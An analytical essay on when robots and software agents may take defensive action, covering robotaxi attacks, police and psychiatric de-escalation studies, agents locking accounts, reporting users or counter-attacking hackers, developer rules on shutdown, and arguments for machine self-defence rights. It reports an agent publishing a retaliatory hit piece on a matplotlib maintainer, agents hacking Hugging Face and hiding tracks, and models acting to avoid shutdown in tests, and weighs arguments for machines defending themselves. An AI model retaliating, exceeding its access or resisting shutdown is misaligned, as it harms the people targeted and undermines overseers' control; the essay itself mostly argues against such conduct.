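If the road ahead is clear, a human driver may retreat by driving away, even with a man hammering on the side window. If the man is standing in front, driving at him is deadly force, because cars kill people easily. The driver may do it only to prevent death or serious injury, and only if nothing milder would work. While the windows hold, as Fulop's did, and the police are on their way, waiting is a milder option. If the windows break, as Watson's did, and somebody who has threatened to kill the passengers starts coming through, the driver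 has a strong case for moving.

Waymo's staff refused to move the car in both cases. Refusing to move because someone is "nearby" is too cautious, since it treats a person beside the car like a person in front of it. A firm rule against driving *at* people is much easier to defend. Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in February 2026. If its software wrongly decided in one ride out of 100,000 that a person in the road was a deadly threat, at least four cars a week would drive at somebody harmless. Letting the passenger decide would be no better, because a drunk passenger could press the emergency button and send a vehicle weighing two tonnes or more at someone.

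Most of the improvement could come from leaving earlier. A car that stops a few metres behind the vehicle in front has room to pull out when a stranger starts shouting and walking towards it. Vehicle design also matters. Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025) describes a robotaxi with identical ends, which can drive off in the opposite direction without turning round. Two people could still block both ends, but one person could do so only with enough traffic cones.

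If an attacker is beside the car and the road ahead is clear, a remote employee who can see the camera images should be able to tell the car to creep forward. A bump at 2 mph poses little danger, but a person who slips under a wheel may die, so the car must stop if anyone moves into its path. These attacks lasted six and ten minutes, which is enough time for a human to approve the move.

A remote operator can also play a recorded message outside the vehicle to what Zoox labels a "bad actor": "Keep away from the vehicle. You're being recorded." This may deter a vandal who is worried about prosecution, but it could also enrage a man who is already shouting about robots. Zoox publishes no evidence either way. The plan also gives police a two-way audio link through the doors, and a calm human voice might de-escalate better than a recording.

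### What counts as de-escalation

*De-escalation* means using words, time and distance to calm an encounter so that less force is needed, or none. Police forces use the word more loosely. Engel and Cherkauskas (2026) collected about a dozen definitions in *Reassessing Police De-escalation Training*. Some describe an outcome, a peaceful ending, while others describe a set of techniques. If de-escalation means the peaceful ending, no test can show that it failed, because an officer who talks patiently for an hour and then has to wrestle the man to the ground does not count as having de-escalated.

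De-escalation techniques often fail to prevent force. In Oklahoma City, supervisors recorded some form of de-escalation in nearly 90% of more than 1,300 incidents in which officers used force. These data don't show how often de-escalation succeeds, because they exclude encounters that ended without force. Officers there often talked from a safe position or contained the person, but they seldom disengaged or moved back, which they usually considered inappropriate.

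Some of the techniques are *relational*, such as listening, showing empathy and building rapport. Others are *tactical*, such as planning the approach, keeping one's temper, and using distance and cover. The tactical ones are likely to be much easier for a machine.

### Eight police studies

Police departments adopted this training well before anyone knew whether it worked. A 2020 review found 64 evaluations of de-escalation training, mostly in nursing and psychiatry, and none in policing. By 2021, 77 of the 100 largest American cities required officers to de-escalate when possible. Engel and Cherkauskas have now found eight studies that measured what officers did in the field and used a reasonably strong design:

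| Place | Design | Officers | Use of force | Injuries to the public | Injuries to officers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | Randomised | 2,070 | −23% | Not measured | −48% |
| Louisville | Randomised, staggered | 1,049 | −28% | −26% | −36% |
| Indianapolis | Randomised, staggered | 1,563 | −20% | −25% | No clear effect |
| Virginia Beach | Randomised | 294 | No clear effect | Not measured | Not measured |
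| Tempe | Randomised | 216 | No clear effect overall | −58% | No clear effect |
| Fayetteville and Tucson | Randomised | 451 | No clear effect | Not measured | Not measured |
| Cincinnati | Not randomised | 893 | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Camden | Not randomised | 432 | −40% | Not measured | Not measured |

In Chicago, researchers randomly assigned officers to a new course or a comparison group. Keen or gentle officers should therefore be about equally common in both groups, so any later difference in force is probably due to the course. In four four-hour sessions, held several weeks apart, officers practised looking for other explanations of an ambiguous situation before acting on their first impression. Their performance improved both in simulations and on the street. The injury figure is less reliable because it counts days off for any injury on duty, including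 injuries unrelated to force.

Louisville and Indianapolis wanted to train every officer, which would normally leave no comparison group. Researchers therefore randomised the order in which groups of officers took the course. They could then compare trained groups with groups still waiting, and each group with its own past. If force had fallen because of a quiet winter, it should have fallen among the waiting groups too. The design is weaker than Chicago's in one way, because the number of officers still waiting shrinks to zero as the rollout proceeds.

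Both cities taught a course called ICAT, which the Police Executive Research Forum developed for encounters with people who are unarmed or have a weapon other than a gun. Louisville's version took 16 hours and included acted scenarios. Indianapolis cut it to eight hours of lectures and discussion, and use of force still fell. This is weak evidence against trainers' widespread belief that practice scenarios are essential.

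Camden also taught ICAT. Its 40% fall is the largest in the table, but I would give it the least weight of the four. The figure comes from comparing one department with 36 other large ones in New Jersey, and a department that adopts a new course may be changing other things too. When the researcher compared individual officers instead, the training had no significant effect on serious force.

### Better talk, same force

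Police officers in Virginia Beach took an 11-hour course called Basic Skills of Influence, and researchers then scored footage from their body cameras. The trained officers communicated better but did not use force any less. Researchers who had measured only communication would have called the course a success. A robot maker could easily make the same mistake by showing that its machine speaks soothingly and assuming that fewer people will get hurt.

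Another possibility is that force did fall in Virginia Beach but the study was too small to detect it. Suppose, for illustration, that 150 untrained officers use force 60 times in a year and that training reduces this by 20%. The same number of trained officers would use force 48 times, and a gap of 12 can easily arise by chance. With 750 officers in each group, the counts would be 300 and 240, and a gap of 60 would rarely arise by chance. In the table, force fell in all three studies with more than 1,000 officers but in only one of the five smaller ones, which is consistent with this explanation.

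Size does not explain everything, since Cincinnati trained 893 officers in a course based on ICAT and nothing measurable changed. Engel and Cherkauskas suggest that spreading the sessions over a long period weakened the effect, but Chicago also left weeks between sessions and got good results.

In Tempe, trained officers used force about as often as the others, but injuries to the public were 58% lower. The trained officers may have used milder force, since the study found differences in how often officers used particular types. The study included only 216 officers, so the true effect could be much smaller. Still, a trial of guard robots should measure injuries as well as incidents, because a count of incidents doesn't distinguish a hand on the elbow from a broken arm.

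Engel also led three of the eight studies, in Louisville, Indianapolis and Cincinnati, so she is partly reviewing her own work. Both randomised trials of ICAT come from her team, and the Indianapolis one was still under peer review in March 2026. She reports her own failure in Cincinnati, which counts in her favour, but I would want an independent team to repeat the ICAT result before treating it as settled. I think the eight studies show that some courses reduce force by roughly a fifth to a quarter in large departments, but that de-escalation training in general has no dependable effect.

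### Psychiatric wards

Hospitals have tested de-escalation for longer. Nurses on psychiatric wards regularly face violent patients and sometimes restrain them, sedate them or lock them in a room. Researchers usually run *cluster-randomised* trials, which randomise whole wards rather than individual nurses, because colleagues on the same ward would copy one another.

The largest well-known trial is Safewards, which the nursing researcher Len Bowers led in and around London. His team randomised 31 wards at 15 hospitals. About half adopted ten changes, such as softening bad news, saying something positive about each patient when shifts changed, and keeping a box of calming objects. The other wards got a programme to improve staff health, so that any effect of novelty would apply to both groups. Conflict, which included aggression, self-harm and absconding, fell by 15% relative to the comparison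 wards. Containment, such as restraint, seclusion and extra sedation, fell by 26%.

A Finnish trial tested a more intensive programme on men with psychotic illnesses in a high-security hospital. On the two wards that adopted it, time in seclusion or restraint fell from 110 to 56 hours per 100 patient-days, while on the two comparison wards it rose from 133 to 150. Violence did not increase, so using less seclusion and restraint does not seem to have made staff less safe. However, the trial covered only four wards, so one unusual ward manager could account for much of the difference.

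Both programmes changed daily life on the ward long before anyone became angry, and the nurses knew the patients, often for weeks. A guard robot that meets an angry stranger for half a minute has neither advantage, so these results are better evidence for designing calmer shops than for giving robots a script for calming people.

### What a machine can use

Of the police de-escalation tactics, using time, distance and patience should transfer best to robots. An officer who steps back may worry about being stabbed or looking weak, and he has other calls to answer. A robot protecting only itself can keep backing away as long as it has room, and waiting does harm only if someone is getting hurt in the meantime. The police studies do not test retreat directly, because officers so rarely disengage, but the reasoning depends little on who is retreating.

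The Chicago course may also transfer to machines in a different form. It taught officers to consider what else a movement might mean, and engineers can make software score several explanations for a movement before acting. This might prevent some mistaken uses of force, but it would not calm anyone down.

Rapport is the most doubtful. An officer can say that he has a son the same age, and a drunk man may believe him. The same statement would be false coming from a robot, and teaching machines to say it would be a bad way to earn people's trust. Some people may find a machine easier to deal with because it has no pride to wound. But the man who attacked Fulop's taxi was angry with the passengers for "giving money to a robot", and it's hard to imagine a robot calming him down.

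Two problems with training human officers mostly disappear with robots. Surveys show that officers report using their new skills more when they think colleagues and supervisors support the training, but a robot's behaviour doesn't depend on that support. Also, in two of the four studies that followed officers' attitudes over time, the early improvement shrank. Software doesn't degrade this way, although an update can change its behaviour suddenly.

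Engel and Cherkauskas summarise decades of research showing that police departments with stricter policies on force use less of it. Departments that make officers document every time they point a gun have fewer shootings, and a review of the early research found no loss of officer safety from restrictive policies. Much of this evidence is correlational, and departments that are already careful may be the ones that adopt strict rules. But the findings on rules may still be more useful for machines than those on training, because a manufacturer can build a limit on force directly into a robot, whereas a written policy affects what officers do only through training, habit and supervision.

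### Robots that run away

Few studies have examined robots that face aggressive people, and the best-known experiment involved children. Dražen Brščić and his colleagues put a robot in a Japanese shopping mall, where children blocked its way, insulted it, and sometimes kicked and punched it. The researchers combined a statistical model of when such abuse occurred with a simulation of how pedestrians move, so that the robot could predict abuse and leave for places with adults before it began. Children abused the robot less often when it used the model.

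This is the best kind of retreat because it happened before there was anything to defend against. Even an uncertain forecast justifies moving away, since if it is wrong, the robot has only walked a short distance unnecessarily.

Shelly, a tortoise-shaped robot from South Korea, cannot run away. When a child hits it, it pulls in its head and legs and stops playing for a few seconds. In tests, children hit it less when it did this, presumably because hitting it stopped the game. A shop robot could do something similar by going still and unresponsive when someone shoves it to amuse friends.

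Neither experiment provides much evidence about adults who want to cause damage. A child looking for entertainment gives up when the robot gets boring, but the man in Denver brought his own cones, which suggests he planned ahead. The robots in the experiments also had no one to protect.

### Stepping back in the shop

Under the wider duty, the robot in version A of the shop example should move away from the customer and stay near the staff. If he follows it, a shop assistant can deal with him.

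Version B is almost as easy. A robot standing in the doorway should step aside when the thief comes running, because a collision could injure him and whoever is behind him. It can offer him help earlier, while he is still at the shelf, so that he can put the phone back without a scene.

In version C, a robot that retreats alone abandons the customer, so it should retreat with her if it can, by calling her behind the counter and closing the gate after her. Talking to the attacker is worth trying while he is still shouting, but the police and hospital trials provide no evidence that words from a machine will stop him once he is swinging.

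Version D reverses the rule because the owner is reaching for the off switch. Stepping back is the mildest response a robot can make to a customer, but here it would be resistance. A robot trained to avoid every approaching hand would also avoid being shut down. The robot should therefore move away from shoves and blows but keep still when anyone reaches for the emergency stop. A vandal could exploit this to turn the robot off, and the shop would then have to turn it back on.

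## Software agents: resisting, obstructing and harming without a body

Suppose the shop also runs a software agent that answers customers on the website, issues refunds, pays suppliers and monitors the shop's computers for intruders. The agent can't push anyone or be pushed, but it can still do people serious harm, often more slowly than the humanoid and out of their sight. A customer knows at once if the robot wrongly tackles her, but if the agent wrongly reports her for fraud, she may find out a month later, when her bank closes her account without telling her why.

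### What takes the place of force

A software agent can stop doing things for a person, or it can use its accounts and tools against them. This table ranks the main possibilities, starting with the mildest:

| Action | Usual grade | How soon it hurts | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending a conversation | Resist | At once, but slightly | The user, by starting another |
| Withholding work | Resist | By the deadline for the work | The user, by getting it done elsewhere |
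| Locking an account | Obstruct | Minutes to days | Whoever runs the account |
| Reporting someone | Harm | Days to months | The body that received the report, in part |
| Publishing against someone | Harm | Hours | Nobody, once others have copied it |
| Counter-attacking a computer | Harm | Seconds | Its owner, if there are backups |

Whether an act counts as resisting, obstructing or harming can depend on the circumstances. An agent that refuses to run the payroll on the last day of the month harms staff who have done nothing wrong. Locking someone out of a game only obstructs them, but locking them out of the email account that resets all their other passwords comes close to harm. Harm is not always wrongful, since a report that stops a real fraudster damages his interests with good reason.

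Most of these actions do not count as force in law. The Model Penal Code's self-defence rules concern force against a person, and a shop needs no more justification to end a chat than to hang up the phone. Contract, privacy and defamation law cover most of the actions in the middle of the table. For those actions, imminence and proportionality are more useful as rules for designing the agent than as defences in court.

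Sometimes a software agent's mildest option is also a complete defence, which is never true for the robot facing a man with a knife. In a software counterpart to version C of the shop example, a man messages the shop, says he is a customer's husband and asks for her delivery address. Refusing keeps the address from him if he is stalking her, and if he really is her husband, he can ask her himself.

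### Waiting for a human

The knife attack left 2.5 seconds, too little for a human to review the robot's decision. Threats to accounts and data vary much more. A thief can copy a customer database in minutes, and nobody can call the copies back, whereas a dishonest supplier may send inflated invoices for a year. For a software agent, the useful deadline is the moment at which the harm becomes irreversible. It should act alone only if

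time until the harm is irreversible < time a human needs to respond

Suppose a payment of £40,000 is due to leave in ten minutes for a supplier's account that the agent suspects a fraudster controls, and the owner usually answers messages within half an hour. The agent cannot wait for her, so it may hold the payment. If the payment is not due until Friday, it should ask her first. Even when it cannot wait, it should choose an action that she can reverse when she reads her messages, such as holding the payment, rather than one she cannot, such as telling the supplier's other customers that he is a crook.

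Proportionality also depends on how quickly a person reviews the agent's decision. Suppose the agent locks the account of a trader who sells through the shop's website and loses £30 in sales for every hour he is locked out. If a person reviews the lock within twenty minutes, a mistake costs him £10. If the lock starts at six on Friday evening and nobody reviews it until nine on Monday morning, a mistake costs him £1,890. A lock that is proportionate at a company with a night desk may therefore be excessive, on the same evidence, at a shop that closes for the weekend. The lock could expire unless a person renews it, although this suits a suspicious refund better than a stolen password.

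### Defence by hanging up

In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic gave two of its Claude models, Opus 4 and 4.1, the ability to end conversations in its consumer chat service. *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) reserves this for extreme cases in which a user persists with abuse or harmful requests, such as demands for sexual content involving minors. The model must first try several times to redirect the conversation, unless the user asks it to end the chat. Anthropic also directs it not to end a conversation when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

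Ending a conversation is a defence by withdrawal. Its conditions resemble the wider duty to retreat that suits a shop robot, including the condition that leaving should not make anybody worse off. Imminent danger usually supports defensive action, but here an imminent danger to a person is a reason for the model to stay. The user loses very little, because although he can no longer send messages in that conversation, he can open a new one immediately, or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

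Ending a conversation is a mild measure that is easy to justify but gives little protection, since a determined user can return within seconds. It also seems hard to trigger. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* describes its reporter's attempt to trigger it, in which the model kept chatting. One attempt is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with a rule that reserves ending a conversation for a last resort.

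Anthropic built the feature mainly as a precaution in case models have interests. A shop has simpler reasons to want something similar. If a customer does nothing but insult the shop's agent, which is the software equivalent of the shove in version A, the agent can end the chat and give him a number for the staff. It should not also cancel his order, because that would punish him without protecting anyone.

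### The maintainer who said no

In February 2026, an AI agent punished Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts that people download about 130 million times a month. Maintainers decide which outside contributions to accept. An account called MJ Rathbun offered a small change in response to a suggestion for making the software slightly faster. The suggestion was labelled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026), which projects use to mark jobs that suit newcomers. The account apparently belonged to an agent running on OpenClaw, software that lets people run AI agents on their own computers with very little supervision. Matplotlib requires a human who understands the code to take part in every contribution, so Shambaugh closed the request.

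The agent responded with a blog post attacking Shambaugh by name. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he describes how it went through his past contributions to cast him as a hypocrite, searched the internet for his personal information and presented invented details as fact. The post accused him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". A second post listed what the agent had learned, including "Fight back". The agent later apologised but kept submitting code to other projects.

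The post used the language of self-defence but met none of its conditions. Shambaugh had made no unlawful threat, because a maintainer is free to turn down code. The rejection had already happened, so there was no harm left to avert. To get the improvement adopted, the agent could have asked its operator to take over the request, or published its own version of the library, which open-source licences allow. Damaging Shambaugh's reputation was also far out of proportion to the harm of slightly slower charts.

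A simple way to separate defence from retaliation is to ask what the action would prevent if it worked. Suppose Shambaugh had falsely written that MJ Rathbun's operator was spreading malicious software. A short factual correction in the same discussion would have been defensive, because it would have limited the damage from the accusation. An essay about his psychology would not have limited that damage. Shambaugh thinks the real post was meant to shame him into accepting the code, which would make it coercion as well as revenge. Private defenders have no right to hurt someone as a warning to others, so an agent could not justify attacking one maintainer on the grounds that it would deter the rest from rejecting good code.

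It is less certain that the agent acted by itself. Its operator came forward anonymously and denied ordering the post or reading it before it appeared. In a later instalment of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted autonomously at 75%, that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20%, and that a human wrote it while posing as an AI at 5%. The 75% seems reasonable, but it is one person's estimate. He argues that the rejected code, the attack and the apology all fell within 59 continuous hours of activity, and that the research and long posts came too fast for a person working by hand. But the operator can't be verified, and there are no logs beyond what the agent did in public. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* also refers to an "alleged AI agent", and notes that Moltbook,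 a social network for such agents, had contained a lot of human activity passing as AI.

If the operator did direct the attack, the operator was retaliating and the agent was only the instrument. If not, the operator still set the conditions for it. The file that defined the agent's personality described it as a "scientific programming God", told it "Don't stand down", and warned it not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" it. The operator told the agent to blog frequently and, when it passed on comments about its work, usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The agent could edit its personality file, and the operator does not know when the line about not standing down was added. Even so, giving an agent a combative character and a public blog, then declining to read what it writes, is a little like setting a spring gun and leaving it unattended.

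The file also contained a rule against behaving obnoxiously, but the agent published the attack anyway. Requiring human approval for any post about a named person would have been far more dependable than that rule. Publishing is rarely urgent, so the delay would barely hinder an honest agent.

The operator's ignorance of the post may not be much of an excuse in a civil case. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the exact way it comes about, and that deployers should expect this sort of harm now that reports of agents exceeding their instructions are public. It also cites a Canadian tribunal that rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The practical obstacle is finding the deployer. Shambaugh considered it impossible to find out whose computer such an agent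 was running on, and he learned something about this one's operator only because the operator chose to write publicly.

### Block, trace or strike back

Attribution is an even bigger problem when an agent is fighting a hacker. Suppose the shop's agent notices at three in the morning that somebody is using the bookkeeper's password to copy customer records. This is version B with data in place of stock. The agent can block the intruder, trace him or strike back at his computer.

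Blocking is easy to justify. The theft is happening now, within minutes the copies will be impossible to retrieve, and ending the session or disconnecting the server affects only the shop's own machines. The agent hardly needs to know who the intruder is, because if it turns out to be the bookkeeper catching up on her work, she loses a few hours and can report the mistake the next morning.

Tracing is lawful as long as the agent uses only the shop's own records. It can note the connection's source address and pass it to the police and to the company that hosts the other computer. Logging into that computer to look around may be unlawful, even if the agent changes nothing there.

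In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it, or to damage one deliberately by sending it malicious code. The act covers practically every computer connected to the internet. In the United Kingdom, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 forbids knowingly gaining unauthorised access, as well as unauthorised acts intended to impair a computer. Neither statute contains an exception for victims who hit back. Authorisation must come from someone entitled to control the computer, and a burglary does not entitle the shop to control the burglar's equipment. Police and intelligence agencies can obtain legal powers to break into computers, but a shop cannot, so it has none to delegate to its agent.

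In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 authorised companies to take defensive measures on their own systems, but excluded measures that destroy or substantially harm someone else's systems. A 2017 bill, the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, would have let victims enter an attacker's computer to identify the attacker or interrupt the attack if they notified the FBI first, but Congress did not pass it.

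A software agent that counter-attacks a data thief is usually punishing him rather than defending anyone, because by then blocking has stopped whatever could still be stopped. Supporters of counter-attack rightly object that the police are slow, that the thief may live in a country that will never extradite him, and that thousands of customers suffer if he sells their details. They can also point to the Model Penal Code, which lets a shop assistant chase a thief and take back a phone. But the assistant ends the loss by recovering the phone, while an agent that deletes a stolen file cannot know whether the thief has another copy.

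Hackers tend to work through other people's machines. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack has passed through three computers and the agent identifies each previous link correctly 90% of the time. It will trace the whole chain correctly only about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and even a correct trace identifies only a computer, not the person who used it. If the agent attacks the nearest computer instead, it will probably hit another victim. That machine might hold a dentist's appointments or run hospital equipment, and the agent cannot judge whether its counter-attack is proportionate without knowing what the machine is used for. An attacker can also leave false clues so that two of his enemies attack each other.

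The attacker may be another company's agent. In July 2026 roughly 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and at times tried to cover their tracks, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). If a victim's agent counterattacks, it may damage innocent machines along the route and provoke the other side's automated defences. Once the victim knows which company runs the agents, phoning that company could do more good. Victims and governments can also go to court. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. A lawsuit is slow, but it lets the defendant dispute the attribution before having to pay.

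So the ban on private counter-attack should apply to all agents, even those that trace attackers accurately. Better tracing would weaken the argument from mistaken identity, but an agent could still block the attack instead, and deleting one copy would still prove little. An agent's speed helps mainly because it can disconnect the shop's server sooner than a human who has to be woken.

### When the suspect is the user

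The agent's position is harder if it suspects the person it works for. Suppose a shop owner asks it to prepare a bank loan application using sales figures double those in the shop's accounts. She may be about to defraud the bank, or she may have opened a second shop whose accounts the agent has never seen.

The agent can decline to write the application, which keeps it from taking part in a possible crime. This is the mildest kind of resistance, because the owner can still write the application herself. It is better for the agent to tell her why it is declining. If it says that the figures do not match and asks where the rest of the sales come from, an innocent owner can explain in a sentence. The drawback is that a guilty owner learns she needs a better lie, though the bank will make its own checks before it lends anything.

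Reporting her to the bank or the police is far more serious. She could lose the loan and perhaps her account, and might not get either back even if the bank later apologised. Nothing here is so urgent that the agent must act before a person has looked at the evidence. Most reports could also be wrong. Suppose agents prepare a million such applications, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and that they recognise 90% of the frauds and wrongly suspect 1% of honest applicants. They would report 900 fraudsters and 9,990 honest people. Somebody with a grudge against the owner could also send her forged documents to trick her agent into reporting her.

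There is still a case for reporting. Human accountants sometimes expose crimes that nobody else could have discovered, and an agent that handles all of a company's paperwork may be the only witness besides the criminals. If the false document were a safety certificate for a lift, people could die if the agent stayed silent. Even then, the report should go first to a human who can check it and has the authority to act. A large company can name a compliance officer to receive such reports. The owner of a small shop has nobody above her, so in extreme cases the report would most naturally go to trained staff at the agent's provider, under terms she accepted when she signed up.

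Banks are a special case because American and British law requires them to report suspicious transactions and generally forbids them to tell the customer they have done so. An agent working for a bank should therefore refer suspicious transactions to the employee who handles such reports, and not mention the report to the customer. The bank, rather than the agent, then decides whether to involve the authorities.

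### What developers tell their models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have all written general rules for how their models should behave towards people who want to stop or misuse them. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's rules, which it calls a constitution, lets Claude openly refuse to take part in something it judges to be wrong. But Claude may not use deception, sabotage or escape to keep its legitimate overseers from correcting it or shutting it down. Anthropic accepts that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders without permission could be right in principle, but wants Claude to rule this out for now because Claude's judgement is not yet good enough and society has no arrangements for handling such reports.

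OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec, lead to much the same result for a different reason. The late-2025 version allows a model to pursue only goals that follow from its instructions. It forbids goals such as self-preservation, evading shutdown, and enforcing law or morality through whistleblowing or vigilantism. The model may still refuse a harmful request. In the loan example, both companies' rules therefore favour declining and explaining over calling the bank. Anthropic presents its restriction as temporary, while OpenAI's follows from a general limit on the goals a model may pursue.

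In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the models it builds. The code would require them never to resist correction or shutdown, to communicate in ways that humans can understand, and to treat any violation of the code as a failure. The last rule matters for defensive action because an agent that broke the code to get past a person it saw as an obstacle would have failed, even if it finished its task. Microsoft invited comments for six weeks and intended to train models on the code afterwards.

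BNN Bloomberg reports that Anthropic calls itself "deeply uncertain" about whether Claude could have moral status, while Microsoft declares its AI "not conscious" and rejects the idea that models might be entitled to rights. But the two companies agree on shutdown. A developer can forbid a model to resist the people responsible for it without first settling whether the model has interests.

All three companies thus allow an agent to refuse a user who wants help with a crime, but forbid it to resist someone with the authority to switch it off. An agent sometimes cannot tell who is giving the order, as when a thief logs in with the owner's password. It can ask for less proof of identity before it stops than before it hands anything over, because the owner can usually restart an agent that a thief has switched off but may never recover money it sends him. If the agent guards a shop, the shop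 also needs an intruder alarm that works without the agent, since a thief could otherwise switch the agent off and steal undetected.

Written rules do not guarantee that a model will comply. In tests, models have acted against people to avoid replacement or shutdown, though Anthropic described its own test scenarios as contrived and extremely unlikely. So in the software counterpart to version D, the owner should be able to turn the agent off without its cooperation, by canceling its passwords and payment rights from a system it cannot alter. Commercial tools for this already exist. Blycha and colleagues describe an NVIDIA platform that confines each agent to an isolated environment and can quarantine it from separate hardware if it tries to leave.

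## Should a machine have defensive rights of its own?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft can forbid their models to resist shutdown without deciding whether a model has interests. But if a machine did have interests, the ban might wrong it, and people would have to ask whether it could ever be entitled to use force to defend itself.

A *defensive right* is a machine's own permission to use force to protect its own interests. It is easy to confuse with delegated defence, in which the machine acts on someone else's authority, because the same movement can fall under either. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* describes defensive situations by listing the threat, the protector and who or what is protected. When a shop assistant holds off a man who is kicking the shop's robot, the list is (human, human, property). If the robot holds him off on the shop's authority, the list is (human,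 robot, property). If the robot held him off under a defensive right, it would be (human, robot, self).

In practice, an owner can call off delegated defence, but she could not call off defence based on the robot's own right. Suppose she sees a drunk regular hitting the robot and tells it to leave him alone because it is insured. Under delegated defence, the robot must stop resisting at once, because its authority to resist came from her. If the robot had its own defensive right, she could not give up that right by forgiving the attacker, just as she cannot forgive an assault on her assistant on his behalf. A defensive right could also justify force against the owner herself, which delegated defence never can.

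### When an attacker becomes liable

Philosophers disagree about why an attacker loses his protection against defensive force. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in *Self-Defense* (1991) that someone who is about to violate your right not to be killed loses, for that moment, his own right not to be killed by you, whether or not he is at fault. Her examples include a lorry driver whom a villain has drugged into temporary madness, and a man falling from a cliff who will crush you unless you tilt your awning and send him to his death.

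McMahan thinks that liability requires moral responsibility for a threat of unjustified harm. The falling man has no such responsibility, so he is not liable. A careful driver whose well-maintained car suddenly veers towards a pedestrian is liable, because he chose to drive knowing that driving carried a small risk.

On both Thomson's and McMahan's accounts, a man who smashes a shop's robot is liable to defensive force for the owner's sake, within the narrow limits on defending property. He is liable to force for the robot's own sake only if the robot has rights he can violate (Thomson) or interests he can harm (McMahan).

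The accounts give different answers if a robot does have rights but nobody can tell. Suppose a customer kicks it, thinking it is a shop fixture. His innocence makes no difference for Thomson, but for McMahan it matters what he had reason to suspect. If people widely knew that a few models might be able to suffer, he took a known risk, with a worse reason than the driver had. If he had no reason to suspect anything, he is hardly responsible and liable to very little defensive force. The same reasoning applies to an owner who tries to switch the robot off.

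McMahan's account is the better guide for machines, since Thomson's would permit them to injure people for mistakes that nobody could have avoided. Under McMahan's account, however, a machine with real interests would have to tolerate some harm from people who could not have known better.

### The bodyguard that has to survive

The most practical argument for a defensive right concerns robots that protect people:

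1. A robot may sometimes use force to protect a person from an attacker.
2. If the attacker disables the robot, the person loses that protection.
3. So the robot may use force to stop him from disabling it.
4. So the robot has a right to defend itself.

The blog Futurist Speaker describes a man who attacks a bodyguard robot first because it stands between him and its client. While he is hitting the robot he is not hitting the client, so a robot that absorbs his blows for twenty seconds is doing its job if she can use that time to run. But if she is trapped, losing the robot exposes her, and the second premise holds.

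Another concern in the blog is that the robot would have to judge threats that do not directly involve harm to people. Allowing the robot to defend itself only when somebody is already attacking a person would limit this problem. Under that rule, it could not use force against a man who shoves it in an otherwise peaceful shop.

The argument fails at its last step. Everything the robot may do under the third line depends on the client's right, so its permission ends once she has safely left by the back door, even if the man is still swinging at the robot. Similarly, a sailor may defend a lifeboat against a man with an axe, but that doesn't imply that the lifeboat has rights.

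### Abuse that nobody answers

Another argument starts from vandalism:

1. People damage machines that never respond, and each attack that goes unanswered encourages more.
2. Machines that used force would discourage these attacks.
3. So machines should have a right to use force against people who damage them.

The shopping-mall experiment in Japan and Denver's trapped taxis give some support to the first premise. But *Robots*, a chapter for criminologists by Lintvedt and Sandvik, cites research suggesting that children abuse robots because they enjoy it or are curious how the robot will react. That counts against the second premise, because a child who hits a robot to see what happens will find it more entertaining if the robot hits back. Millions of people watched the Saratov clip, which suggests that adults would enjoy seeing this too.

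A hard enough blow might deter adults, as a defender of the argument could reply, but it would then be a warning to future vandals rather than a defence against the present one.

Courts are better placed to deal with the abuse, and the law could do more than protect property. Lintvedt and Sandvik describe a proposal to criminalise public violence against robots as an offence against public morality. Such a law would directly address the worry that this violence coarsens the people who commit or watch it, without giving the robot any rights.

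### A machine that people can wrong

The most ambitious argument treats the machine as a victim in its own right:

1. A being that people can wrong has claims against them.
2. Whoever has such a claim may defend it with proportionate force.
3. People can wrong some machines, or will be able to.
4. So those machines may defend themselves.

The philosopher Erica Neely takes a similar position in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019). Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being. Neely considers that unethical for a true AI, because it would deny the AI a right to self-defence. (Asimov's Third Law does tell robots to protect themselves, but only where this conflicts with neither the First Law nor human orders.)

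People can wrong a machine only if it has *moral status*, meaning that others owe it something for its own sake. Most philosophers who write about AI tie this status to sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. They disagree about whether a computer could have such experiences and how anyone would find out.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, try to avoid that dispute. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls's view that someone counts as a person in questions of justice if they have the capacity for a sense of justice and for a view of what is worth pursuing in life. They argue that neither capacity requires feeling anything, so a machine without sentience could in principle be a person. They do not think current AI systems have these capacities or that future ones will develop them spontaneously. Developers would probably have to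 build them in deliberately.

So on this account the third premise is false of today's machines, and it is unproven if the test is sentience. Either way, the argument does not establish a defensive right for a shop robot bought in 2026.

The second premise is doubtful even for beings that clearly have moral status. It is wrong to torment a dog, and a passer-by may stop someone who does. But if the dog bites its tormentor, it neither exercises a right nor abuses one, because it cannot understand the limits on a permission to use force. An artificial person could understand them, so the argument is strongest for artificial persons, which nobody has built yet.

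Even then, a full human right of self-defence would not follow. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reject simply extending human rights to artificial persons, because the two differ in what makes them the same individual over time, what they need to go on existing, and why they cooperate. The right to use force is a good candidate for different treatment. Humans need it largely because a court cannot bring a dead person back, but a destroyed machine might be restorable.

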